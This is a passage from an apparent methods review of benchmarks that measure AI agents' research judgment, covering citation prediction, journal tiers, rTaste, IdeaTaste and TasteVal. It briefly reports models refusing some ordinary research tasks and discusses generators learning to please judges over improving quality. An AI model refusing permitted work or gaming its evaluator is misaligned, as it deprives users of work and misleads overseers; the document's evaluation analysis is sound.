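An early rating and a later result are most plausibly indicators of the same trait when both concern the same quality. Judgments of soundness made from a proposal agree fairly well with those made from the finished paper, at least in clear cases. Predicted and measured effectiveness also concern the same quality, but they were almost unrelated in the Stanford studies. Trained models have had success comparing pairs of ideas, which suggests that descriptions of ideas contain some information about results, even if experts don't extract it in ten minutes. Ratings of novelty and excitement have no similar evidence behind them, and an evaluator should not use them in place of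 results.

These studies also involve two kinds of judgment. A proposal's rating is meant to reflect the proposer's judgment, while the rating's accuracy reflects the rater's. An agent might be good at proposing research and bad at rating it, or the reverse. The models in the studies by Wen's and Mule's groups learned to forecast results, but neither group tested whether the models would propose better research.

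Nearly all of this evidence compares ideas, but an evaluator of research judgment wants to compare agents. Early ratings might rank agents better than they rank single ideas, because averaging over many proposals would remove much of the noise. They could also rank agents worse, if some agents are better at writing proposals that appeal to reviewers. The Stanford studies compared only two sources of ideas, a group of researchers and one AI agent. The early ratings favored the agent, and the later ones slightly favored the researchers. Two sources are far too few to estimate a correlation, but the reversal is a good reason to report early ratings and later results as separate scores until someone has collected both for many agents.

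## Do citations and later publications record good judgment?

Since early ratings are poor forecasts, many evaluators use the published record, which shows what other researchers later read and built on. The record is enormous, and using it is far cheaper than running new projects. Every paper has a date, so an evaluator can give an agent only the literature that existed before a cutoff. The agent also had no influence over which papers people cited.

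That independence is no longer complete. A model may have learned during training which papers became famous, although *LLM-Metrics* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.15 between how strongly a model remembered papers and their citation counts. Zhong and colleagues also note that people now write some papers with help from language models, so recent literature may partly reflect the habits of the models it is supposed to test.

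### Predicting which papers people will cite

A paper's *citation velocity* is the rate at which it gains citations. One small benchmark measured it over 15 months for 38 papers on using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve language models' reasoning. Its designers reasoned that a paper others quickly build on has probably sped up the field. They had a language model summarize each paper's core idea without the results. Other models compared the summaries in pairs, and the designers turned those choices into a ranking.

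Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective, whether they were asked which project to pursue or which would gain citations fastest. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the papers' full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525. The designers consider citation velocity a flawed measure and were wary of concluding that models have worse judgment than people. Their sample also made the task hard, because it covered one narrow topic and left out papers with fewer than 20 citations. Excluding less successful work tends to weaken a correlation, as it does in studies that include only funded grants.

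Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with a much larger study, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential long-term impact, and impact as expected total citations. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and period where one had significantly more citations. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts and, like Wen and colleagues, gave credit only for answers that were right with the two papers in either order. The table shows the results for their best model, which has 30 billion parameters.

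| The model had to pick the paper with | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More citations (same period as the training data) | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations (papers from 2025) | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Higher review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. The trained model's lead of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance. Memory of famous papers doesn't explain the improvement from training, because the improvement remained when Tong and colleagues used only papers published after the underlying models came out. However, papers from 2025 have had less than two years to gain citations, so this test measures early attention rather than the long-term impact in the definition.

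The last two rows look like evidence of convergent validity, since training on citations also improved predictions of reviewers' scores and online attention. They are not evidence of discriminant validity, because a model that had learned only what becomes popular could do well on all four tests. To separate popularity from quality, an evaluator would need pairs in which the more popular paper is the weaker one, perhaps because other researchers failed to reproduce its main result.

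### What else gets a paper cited

Citations have several sources of what psychologists call *criterion contamination*, meaning that a criterion partly reflects things unrelated to the construct. A salesperson's revenue, for example, depends on skill but also on the territory the company assigned.

Prestige is one influence on citations. *Mitigating Consequences of Prestige in Citations of Publications* (2024) discusses the Matthew effect, in which authors and journals attract citations partly because they are already well known. Designers of citation predictors use information related to prestige. *LLM4Impact* (2026), for example, gives its model a paper's authors, institution and venue along with its content.

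Field size also affects citation counts, because a paper in a large field has more readers who could cite it. *MIRAI* (2026), another project on predicting citations, instructs one model to estimate a paper's field and the breadth of its audience as well as its novelty.

Research fashions can change quickly. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that 62.2% of the citations in papers on reward models, which score other models' outputs, went to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on evaluation metrics. A good paper that appears at the wrong time in a fast-moving field may never get much attention.

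Papers can also attract citations because they have already been cited. Suppose that two equally good papers start with one citation each, and that each paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to the citations it already has. In the long run, there is a 50% chance that one paper will have at least three times as many citations as the other. A benchmark based on citations would label the more cited paper as better, although the difference came entirely from early luck.

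A judge can score well by using these influences alone. Suppose that prestige and fashion account for half of the variation in citations within a field and quality for the other half. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a judge who knew everything about prestige and fashion but nothing about quality would pick the more cited of two random papers 75% of the time. The judge would do even better on pairs chosen for their large gaps in citations.

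Citations also miss some good research. Bartoli and Medvet (2013), in *Citation Counts and Evaluation of Researchers in the Internet Age*, argued that it is not unusual for high-quality work to go uncited. A researcher's rank can also depend on how citations are counted. Ding and Cronin (2010), in *Popular and/or Prestigious?*, compared leading researchers in information retrieval by total citations and by citations from highly cited papers. Some ranked high on only one of the two measures.

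Citations still have some value, since they bear some relation to expert opinion. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.568 between review scores and citations for 126 papers. Matching papers by field and date, as Tong and colleagues did, also removes much of the effect of field size and paper age.

As a stricter control, Tong and colleagues also tested their models on 541 pairs linked to the same faculty member and matched by subfield and publication date, and on 245 pairs matched by topic. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points for the same two models on the main test. Prestige and topic therefore probably explain only part of the original improvement, although the controlled pairs may simply have been harder.

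If some scientists consistently choose better problems, comparing papers by the same author can remove part of the judgment an evaluator wants to measure. Controls of this kind also don't remove self-fulfilling attention, which can lead to different outcomes for two papers by the same person on the same topic. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't remove every bias.

### Learning from journals' decisions

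Another option is to use journals' decisions to publish. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on authors' networks and journal prestige, and are unavailable to editors when they decide. They therefore sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and trained language models to predict the tier from a short description of each article. The descriptions covered the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal.

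Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy for the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%, while the 48 journal editors and editorial board members whom Gong and colleagues recruited averaged 36.2% individually. The experts' majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 descriptions where there was no tie. Eleven leading models without the special training averaged 31.1%.

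The trained models were clearly better than the experts at predicting journal tiers, but that doesn't make them better at judging ideas. They were trained on 4,479 examples with answers, while each expert rated eight descriptions without such practice. Editors had also accepted the original articles partly for their methods and results. Someone who judged the ideas perfectly would still get many tiers wrong, because good ideas can lead to disappointing papers.

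The models may have learned which topics and phrases are typical of each journal. Gong and colleagues argue against this explanation because untrained models did little better than chance. That argument is weak, since an untrained model might not be able to match phrases to journal tiers, and training would teach it to do so.

The test with shorter descriptions is more informative. A trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had probably learned more than a writing style. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it depended heavily on the form of the descriptions. Most of what GPT-4.1 learned in management was specific to that field, as it averaged only 37.9% in the other seven fields.

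Publication decisions are also subject to criterion contamination. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked their journal tiers against citation metrics, so the tiers share some of the problems of citations. The standard also changes over time. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent articles and assigned the top tier about 50% too often. The same kind of model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn journals' biases toward incremental work and dominant theories.

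### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

In all of these tests, a model rates other people's research. In *IdeaTaste*, agents instead write their own proposals from literature that ends in 2025. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals on machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. Zhong and colleagues compared the proposals with papers from January to August 2026.

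The comparison of citations starts with the overlap between two documents, which is the number of sources both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If each cites 20 papers and they share 10, the overlap is 10 out of 30, or 33%. Zhong and colleagues find the closest human paper for each proposal and call the average overlap *a*, in effect. They then find the closest proposal for each human paper, which gives a second average, *b*. The citation-matching score is:

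M = 2ab / (a + b)

Agents that all wrote about one popular topic might get a high *a* of 0.30, but they would miss most of the field and get a low *b* of 0.10. Their score would be 0.15, which is closer to *b* than to *a*.

To compare ideas, a language model summarizes each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checks which of these parts each human paper shares with the most similar proposals. Rarer matches get more weight, so a shared research plan counts more than a shared type of contribution.

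On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level comes from comparing the 2026 papers with one another. For ideas it was only 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area, so the agents' raw scores on ideas averaged about 2%. Human authors had an advantage because they could read work that appeared during 2026.

In a study of automated research, Zhong and colleagues gave agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash assigned topics and access to earlier proposals. The agents covered about 95% of the tasks and 91% of the methods in human papers, but only half of the combinations of the two, with each item weighted by how often it appeared in those papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to turn a recognized problem into a concrete approach.

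However, many problems have several reasonable approaches. One 2026 paper reduced data transfers in a large model by retraining the component that selects which parts of the model to use. For the same problem, an AI proposed leaving the model unchanged and loading the necessary parts in advance. The benchmark counts these as different approaches, but that alone is no reason to think the AI's proposal was worse.

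### Are unmatched proposals overlooked or weaker?

Zhong and colleagues used an expert review to check matching against another indicator. They chose 96 proposals and 96 human papers, balanced across areas and models. Half of the proposals overlapped with a 2026 paper, some on the whole idea and some only on the problem, and the sample included those papers. The other half of each group had no counterpart.

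Eleven experienced reviewers took part, and each document received two reviews. Reviewers saw a title, an abstract and a structured summary but not the source, and no reviewer saw both documents in a matched pair. They rated each document on several scales, which Zhong and colleagues converted to a 0 to 100 range.

| | Matched papers | Matched proposals | Unmatched papers | Unmatched proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
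| Soundness | 50 | 41 | 50 | 36 |
| Presentation | 60 | 59 | 65 | 58 |
| Contribution | 53 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Feasibility | 74 | 66 | 76 | 61 |
| Expected success | 69 | 54 | 72 | 47 |
| Overall rating | 50 | 39 | 49 | 38 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. They cite the gap in expected success between papers and proposals, which was 15 points among matched documents and 26 among unmatched ones.

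In a direct comparison, unmatched proposals scored almost eight points lower than matched ones on expected success, but only about one point lower overall and almost the same on contribution. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of 96 reviews is about seven points either way. The difference in expected success may therefore be real, but matching had no detectable relationship with the overall rating.

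The blinding was also imperfect. Reviewers labeled the text AI-generated in 86% of reviews of proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers, so any prejudice against AI writing could have lowered the proposals' scores. Abstracts of finished papers also often mention results, which would make reviewers more likely to expect success. Neither problem explains the difference between matched and unmatched proposals, because reviewers labeled both groups AI-generated equally often and neither group had results to report.

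The scores for individual models are stronger evidence against using matching as an indicator. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, yet reviewers gave it the lowest overall rating, 22.5. They gave the highest rating, 46.9, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was among the models that matched the fewest. These averages are rough because each covers only 16 proposals, but they give no reason to choose an agent by its matching score.

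Even a strong relationship would not have shown that unmatched proposals would fail, because nobody carried out the proposals and expert predictions like these were a poor guide to results in the Stanford studies. The review is some evidence only that experts expect less of unmatched proposals.

### Training on the record

Tong and colleagues used the smaller of their two main citation judges (4 billion parameters) to train models that propose research. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025, a model wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

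Three other language models then compared the new ideas with those from the same generator before training. By majority vote, they preferred the larger trained generator's ideas 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers came from after the training period. But nobody carried out any of these ideas, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, so there are no experimental results or citations to compare with the predictions.

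Tong and colleagues also trained the generator with a judge that had never learned from citations, and the generator's ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement over an even split was therefore possible without citation data. The generator may have learned to propose better research, but it may also have learned to write in ways that language models rate highly.

Training on a useful measure can make it less useful. Suppose a judge's score depends equally on an idea's quality and its superficial appeal, and the two vary independently. The highest-scoring of 100 ordinary proposals will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality, so the score is a good way to choose among them. But an agent trained on that score can learn to make every proposal more appealing. Its scores will then rise even if quality stays the same, so comparing them with an untrained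 agent's scores will be misleading.

A judge's accuracy can also become misleading. If laboratories used a judge trained on citations to decide which projects to fund, those projects would get more staff, publicity and follow-up work, and probably more citations. The judge would then appear to have predicted a success that it had helped to cause.

Cronbach and Meehl's check on coaching would work for a generator trained this way. Evaluators could have people carry out a random sample of its ideas from before and after training, without telling them which were which, and see whether the results improved along with the scores. Tong and colleagues suggest that future work carry out some of the ideas.

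## Do agents pick the better research when asked to choose?

On *TASTE*, the best model agreed with experts only 60% of the time about which proposal was better, but nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts may have been wrong. In *rTaste*, Kanke asked agents to rank small experiments and then had other agents attempt every one.

### Ranking experiments before they run

The seven source papers came from August and September 2026, so there was little follow-up work to copy. For each paper, each of the six models proposed five experiments working alone and another five working as a team. Before any experiment ran, the model estimated each one's chance of passing the threshold it had set and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. One company's system refused the requests in one of the 84 attempts, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

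Separate agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote and ran the code without seeing the rankings or forecasts, and produced results for 412 experiments. Three AI auditors then ranked the experiments in each set by research value.

The agent's first choice was the auditors' favorite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it beat the experiment the agent had written down first by only 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval -8 to 15). First choices were also no more likely than random picks to meet Kanke's main standard for a good experiment, that it be sound, valuable and new.

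The rankings may still have been useful, since the interval includes an advantage large enough to matter. The order of writing can also reflect judgment, because an agent may write down its best idea first. The comparison therefore tests whether ranking the five experiments adds anything to the order in which the agent thought of them. The two picks were the same experiment in 47% of sets, so only the other sets could show a difference.

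The forecasts were more successful. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, while a forecaster who used only the pass rate on the other six papers would have scored 0.240.

But the agents seem to have gained little from their preparation. A new copy of the same model, which read only the paper and the five plans, forecast about as well. The agents' Brier score was 0.006 lower (95% confidence interval, 0.021 lower to 0.009 higher). Kanke points out that the design may partly explain this. Each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so a reader knew much of what the proposer knew. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a Brier score of 0.179.

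### Two counts of good experiments

Kanke counted good experiments in two ways. The first count was of experiments that the AI judges considered sound, valuable and new, and it came to 194 of the 415. The second was of experiments that at least two of three AI reviewers judged both to go beyond the source paper and to be something most researchers would not have thought of, and it came to 126.

The table combines each model's results as a single researcher and as a team. The last column shows the Brier score each model would have received by always forecasting its own overall pass rate.

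| | Sound, valuable and new | Beyond the paper, not obvious | Passed own threshold | Brier score | Brier score for a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 67% | 60% | 30% | 0.169 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 15% | 48% | 0.199 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 60% | 20% | 0.120 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% | 10% | 55% | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27% | 19% | 29% | 0.251 | 0.21 |
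| Muse Spark 1.3 | 11% | 17% | 38% | 0.189 | 0.24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is second on the first count but fifth on the second, behind both smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. The reviewers also recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the two Claude models' experiments than for those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. An evaluator therefore can't say which model proposes the best experiments without deciding how much weight to give originality. Original experiments were rare. Only 5% of the experiments with results opened a new direction, and 44% of all proposals matched an obvious follow-up that the models had listed from the paper alone.

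The pass rates are a poor measure of quality. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests, in which the whole confidence interval had to clear the threshold. The reviewers found informative evidence in half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds, and inconclusive evidence in a fifth of those that passed.

Pass rates also affect the Brier scores. GPT-6 Astra's 0.120 is the lowest partly because its experiments rarely passed, which made them easier to forecast. It beat a constant forecast of its own pass rate by about as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and Muse Spark 1.3 beat theirs. GPT-6 Luna did worse than a constant forecast of its pass rate, though that rate wasn't available in advance.

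All the quality labels in *rTaste* came from language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the study has no human comparison. Those two models often disagreed about novelty. GPT-6.1 Sol found close earlier work for 117 experiments, while Claude Opus 5.5 found it for only 28. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed more on research value (0.56 to 0.69), but this may be because they share preferences that human researchers don't have.

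Some evidence supports the labels. When another model inserted a defect into copies of ten experiments, the auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms about the originals. But this tests whether they notice broken experiments, and is only weak evidence of whether they know which experiments are worth running. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol led the second count according to each of the three reviewers separately, so any bias GPT-6.1 Sol has toward its own company's models can't fully explain their lead.

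The auditors saw the results before ranking the experiments, and they ranked sound experiments higher if those experiments had passed. Agents chose before the results were known, but they also tended to favor experiments that later passed. Of their first choices, 47% passed, compared with 29% of their last choices. Some of the agreement between agents and auditors may therefore come from a shared preference for positive results. Kanke thinks the auditors favored the experiments that passed mostly because their evidence was clearer, which would be a good reason. Having auditors rank the plans without seeing the results could show how much the outcomes affected their rankings.

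### When the order changes the answer

The order of the options can influence a choice even when it has nothing to do with their quality, which is a form of method variance. Agents in *rTaste* saw their experiments in the order they had written them, and they ranked the first one highest far more often than the 20% expected if order made no difference. Model copies that hadn't written the experiments also ranked the first one highest in 39% of sets, on average.

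An experiment's position in the set may have influenced the models' rankings, but so may its content. Agents tended to write obvious experiments first (the first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of sets, and the fifth in 35%), and the models also tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher. Shuffling the five experiments before asking for a ranking would separate the two explanations.

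In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) measured the effect of order directly. They showed eight models the goal and results of a machine-learning project, along with two directions it could take next. One direction came from the recommendations in the project's own paper, and the other from those in a similar paper about a different project. Each model saw all 80 pairs, drawn from 19 papers, once in each order.

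| Outcome | Lowest model | Highest model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' direction both times | 45.0% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Other direction both times | 15.0% | 36.2% | 25% |
| Answer changed with the order | 12.5% | 28.7% | 50% |

Both orders presented the same research, so the changed answers can't reflect a firm view of its quality. They may reflect reasonable indifference, because a model that rates two directions equally still has to pick one. Letting models decline to choose, or asking how confident they are, would help distinguish indifference from a habit of picking whichever comes first.

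Asking in both orders removes some method variance, but the way an evaluator scores the answers can introduce more. Suppose two models each recognize the better direction in half of the pairs. In the other half, one always picks the first option, and the other picks whichever sounds more familiar, which is right half the time. If each pair appears once, in random order, both models average 75%. If they get credit only for being right in both orders, the model that picks the first option drops to 50% and the other stays at 75%, although both recognize the better direction equally often. Evaluators should therefore separately report the share of answers that change with the order, as Trehan and Chopra do.

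### Is the researchers' own next step a right answer?

Trehan and Chopra avoid calling the authors' direction correct. The alternative is also a real proposal by researchers, and it may be better. Authors may mention future work they don't intend to do, or leave out their best idea so that nobody else gets to it first.

One project team built a scientific assistant that passes requests to specialist agents and picks the right agent 90% of the time. The team recommended better software for coordinating the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the other direction, keeping agents on track through long tasks. It reasoned that ten steps in a row, each with a 90% chance of success, would all succeed only about 35% of the time. When Trehan and Chopra asked it to predict the team's choice, it switched to the team's direction. The benchmark counts the model's first answer as a disagreement, but the reasoning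 behind it was sensible.

The models often shared such disagreements. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the other direction in both orders. They may have made the same mistake, or they may have noticed something the authors missed. Finding out which would require, at a minimum, carrying out both directions.

An agent can also agree with the authors simply by matching text. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer in meaning to the project description, according to a standard method for comparing texts. A program that always picked the closer direction would have scored 80%, well above every model. Trehan and Chopra take this gap as evidence that the models weren't just matching text, but an agent could still raise its score by staying close to what the project had already done.

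Their small human pilot suggests people don't find the authors' choice obvious either. Ten participants gave 108 responses on 23 of the pairs, seeing each pair in only one order. They declined to choose in 13 responses and agreed with the authors in 58 (61%) of the other 95. Even if all the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 70%.

The models' scores look lower than they would on the test the participants took, because a model had to agree with the authors in both orders of a pair. Counting half of the answers that changed with the order as agreement gives 76% for the top model, Gemini 3 Pro, and between 54% and 59% for the lowest. But the participants saw a selected set of pairs, so these figures don't show whether models or people agree with authors more.

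Researchers' actual next steps may be a better guide than the recommendations at the end of their papers. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed these steps from the saved code histories of 599 projects, all linked to NeurIPS papers from 2022 to 2025. They used a language model to group the code changes into 13,271 research decisions, such as adding a component to a method or testing a much deeper model. They also trained models on these histories to suggest the next decision.

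By the end of the histories, the researchers had kept 76.3% of the decisions, replaced 12.1% and removed 11.5% without a clear successor. If a benchmark rewarded agents for choosing the same next step as the researchers, nearly a quarter of its right answers would be steps the researchers later reversed. Some of those steps were probably still worth taking because the researchers learned from them. The steps they kept weren't necessarily the best available either, and the histories don't show ideas that nobody coded. Only about 4% of the papers had a detailed enough history to include, so the projects may not be typical.

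Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) takes the opposite approach, using moments when the researcher's next step was poor. Anthropic searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which had access to the rest of the session, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

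Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison of models and people. The selection alone could produce a high win rate. For example, two equally good researchers might each take a poor step half of the time, independently of each other. If an evaluator selects the moments when the first took a poor step, the second will have taken a good one in half of them. In the other half both steps are poor, and a judge might split those evenly. The second researcher would then win 75% of the time despite being no better. If the evaluator instead selected the moments when the first took a good step, the second would win only 25% of the time.

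Anthropic ran a check of this kind on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which is good evidence that it doesn't simply favor AI suggestions. If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, and every moment is either a detour or a strong step, more than about 68% of moments would have to be detours for the model to win a majority of comparisons.

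The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. If the results are treated as separate samples of 129 moments each, the 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is probably real but could be small. Nobody tried the models' suggestions. The judge also had access to the eventual solution, so it may have favored suggestions that resembled it even when the evidence at the time gave little reason to make them.

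### Choices that spend a budget

An agent can also choose which experiments to run with limited computing time. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that repeatedly rewrites the best machine-learning program it has found so far. It had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 tasks and attempted every task ten times. At each step, it wrote 15 candidate programs but ran only one in full.

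Foster and colleagues compared three ways of picking that program. The baseline picked at random. In the second version, a language model read the earlier programs and their scores, then compared the candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament. In the third version, the model first ran small pilot experiments at most of the steps, using up to five minutes of the agent's GPU time. Qwen3.6-27B both wrote the programs and chose among them, so any improvement didn't come from using a stronger model to choose.

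On the scale below, 0 is the worst score any agent achieved and 1 is the best published result. The last row comes from running all 15 candidates at every step and keeping the best, with only the winner's running time counted against the 24 hours. No real agent could do this, but it provides a ceiling.

| How the agent picked a program | Mean score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
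| By comparing descriptions and code | 0.711 | 42% |
| By comparing them after pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% |
| By running all 15 | 0.748 | 100% |

This comes closer to measuring regret than a forced-choice score does, because it estimates what better choices would have achieved. But the ceiling uses the best immediate score at each step, which isn't the true maximum because an ordinary-looking program might have led to a better program later.

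The gains are modest but probably real. A random run of either improved version would beat a random baseline run on the same task about 59% of the time, and the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals were just above 50%. Both versions reached the baseline's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. The two versions were almost equally likely to beat the baseline, so the evidence that pilots add anything to careful reading is weaker than the mean scores suggest.

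A choice that spends a budget is stronger evidence of judgment than a stated preference, partly because the final program's score shows which option was right. An agent can't improve that score by sharing a reviewer's tastes. The random baseline has the same model, software and time limit, so little differs except how options are chosen. This comparison can therefore isolate the effect of choosing, which correlations between scores can't do.

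A budget also gives more weight to the choices that matter. Suppose an agent picks correctly in nine pairs where the better option is worth 1 point more, but wrongly in a tenth pair where it is worth 20 points more. Its forced-choice score is 90%, but it has gained 9 points and lost 20. In a real project, a bad choice also uses up time and affects what the agent can learn next. None of this applied to the rankings in *rTaste*, because the agents knew that all five experiments would run. Kanke suggests that an agent might reason more carefully if its ranking decided which experiments ran.

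Foster and colleagues also asked models to choose between programs, using 1,000 pairs from earlier runs. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the program that led to the better result 65% to 67% of the time. When GPT-5 could run pilot experiments of up to five minutes, its accuracy rose to 79%, and a four-hour limit raised it to 84%. Running a short pilot improved accuracy far more than switching between leading models. But pilots require coding skill as well as judgment, so an evaluator who wants to measure foresight should report accuracy with and without them.

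In the full runs, better choices tended to accompany better final results. Foster and colleagues measured how far each chosen program's score exceeded the average score of its 15 candidates. This difference had a correlation of 0.55 with the final score. Part of the correlation follows from the setup, because the agent submits the highest-scoring program it has run.

All of these tasks had a fixed goal and a number to improve, so the results concern only tactical judgment. They also come from one agent design and one model. Comparing the choosers with a simple rule, such as always running the shortest program, would help show how much of the gain depends on judgment.

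Kanke proposes a study closer to open-ended research, in which an agent divides a fixed budget among its own experiments and can change its plan after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget for comparison. Adding a group of agents that spends the budget at random would show whether the agents' choices are better than chance. Someone would still have to judge which results were valuable, preferably human experts who don't know how each experiment was chosen.

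## Does an agent's conduct during a project match its final result?

Foster and colleagues tested how well an agent chose among programs it had already written. An agent that runs a whole project also has to decide what to try next, when to repeat a test and when to give up. If these decisions and the final result reflect the same research judgment, agents that conduct their projects well should also get better results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a good test of this because it reports both conduct and results for 20 models and a group of human experts.

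### How *TasteVal* works

The model under test plans experiments on eight machine-learning problems, which include choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these problems secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another problem that they had decided not to use. It provides about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages, with more than 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu. The task is to pick the 500 million tokens that will best teach a small model to predict clean text in all nine.

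A sensible first experiment would give each language an equal share, with no filtering, as a baseline for later attempts. The model under test describes each experiment, and a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 runs it and reports the results. Another model rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself. The process continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one GPU or 120 hours have passed. The model under test receives its score on one set of data, but a hidden set determines the final score.

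The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks, and at least two experts attempted each task. They had the same budget and coding agent as the models, but couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and compared its average result with this baseline, which was the best of about three human attempts.

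### One run, two scores

Jaffe and Sherburn put every result on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. They illustrate their two measures with an example in which the expert reaches 1 after 40 GPU hours, while the model reaches 1 after 20 GPU hours and ends at 1.5.

The *performance multiplier* compares final scores and ignores how long they took. Here it is 1.5 divided by 1, or 1.5.

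The *compute multiplier* compares how much computing the two needed to reach the same score, which is always the final score of the weaker run:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget, and the stronger run counts as having used only the hours it took to reach the weaker run's final score. In this example, the compute multiplier is the expert's 40 hours divided by the model's 20, or 2. If the model had instead finished at 0.6, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10 divided by 40, or 0.25. Many models are too far from the expert level for this comparison to work well, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result.

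Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its performance multiplier was 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31). It refused one of the eight tasks, but dropping that task from the comparison hardly changed its compute multiplier. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Cheating is an unlikely explanation, since an AI auditor found no rule-breaking in the final submissions of the four leading models. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) points out that 2.3 measures efficiency on these tasks and doesn't mean the model is 2.3 times better than a researcher in general.

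The two scores have different trends. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant change in pace.

### Two traits or two scales?

Comparing 3.0 months with 14.6 exaggerates the difference, because the first figure covers only the recent period. From GPT-4 in June 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the compute multiplier rose about 85-fold, doubling every six months, and the performance multiplier rose about fivefold, doubling every 16 months. Growth in the performance multiplier may have sped up recently too. The most likely date for a change in its trend was also December 2025, but the evidence for any change was weak (p = 0.12).

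The remaining difference could arise even if both scores measure the same trait. Early in a project, more computing often brings large gains. If an expert scores 0.5 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, a model that is half as efficient will score 0.5 after 40 hours, so its compute and performance multipliers will both be 0.5. Later, progress usually slows. If the expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, a model that is always 0.05 ahead will reach 1.00 after 20 hours. Its compute multiplier will be 2, but its performance multiplier will be only 1.05.

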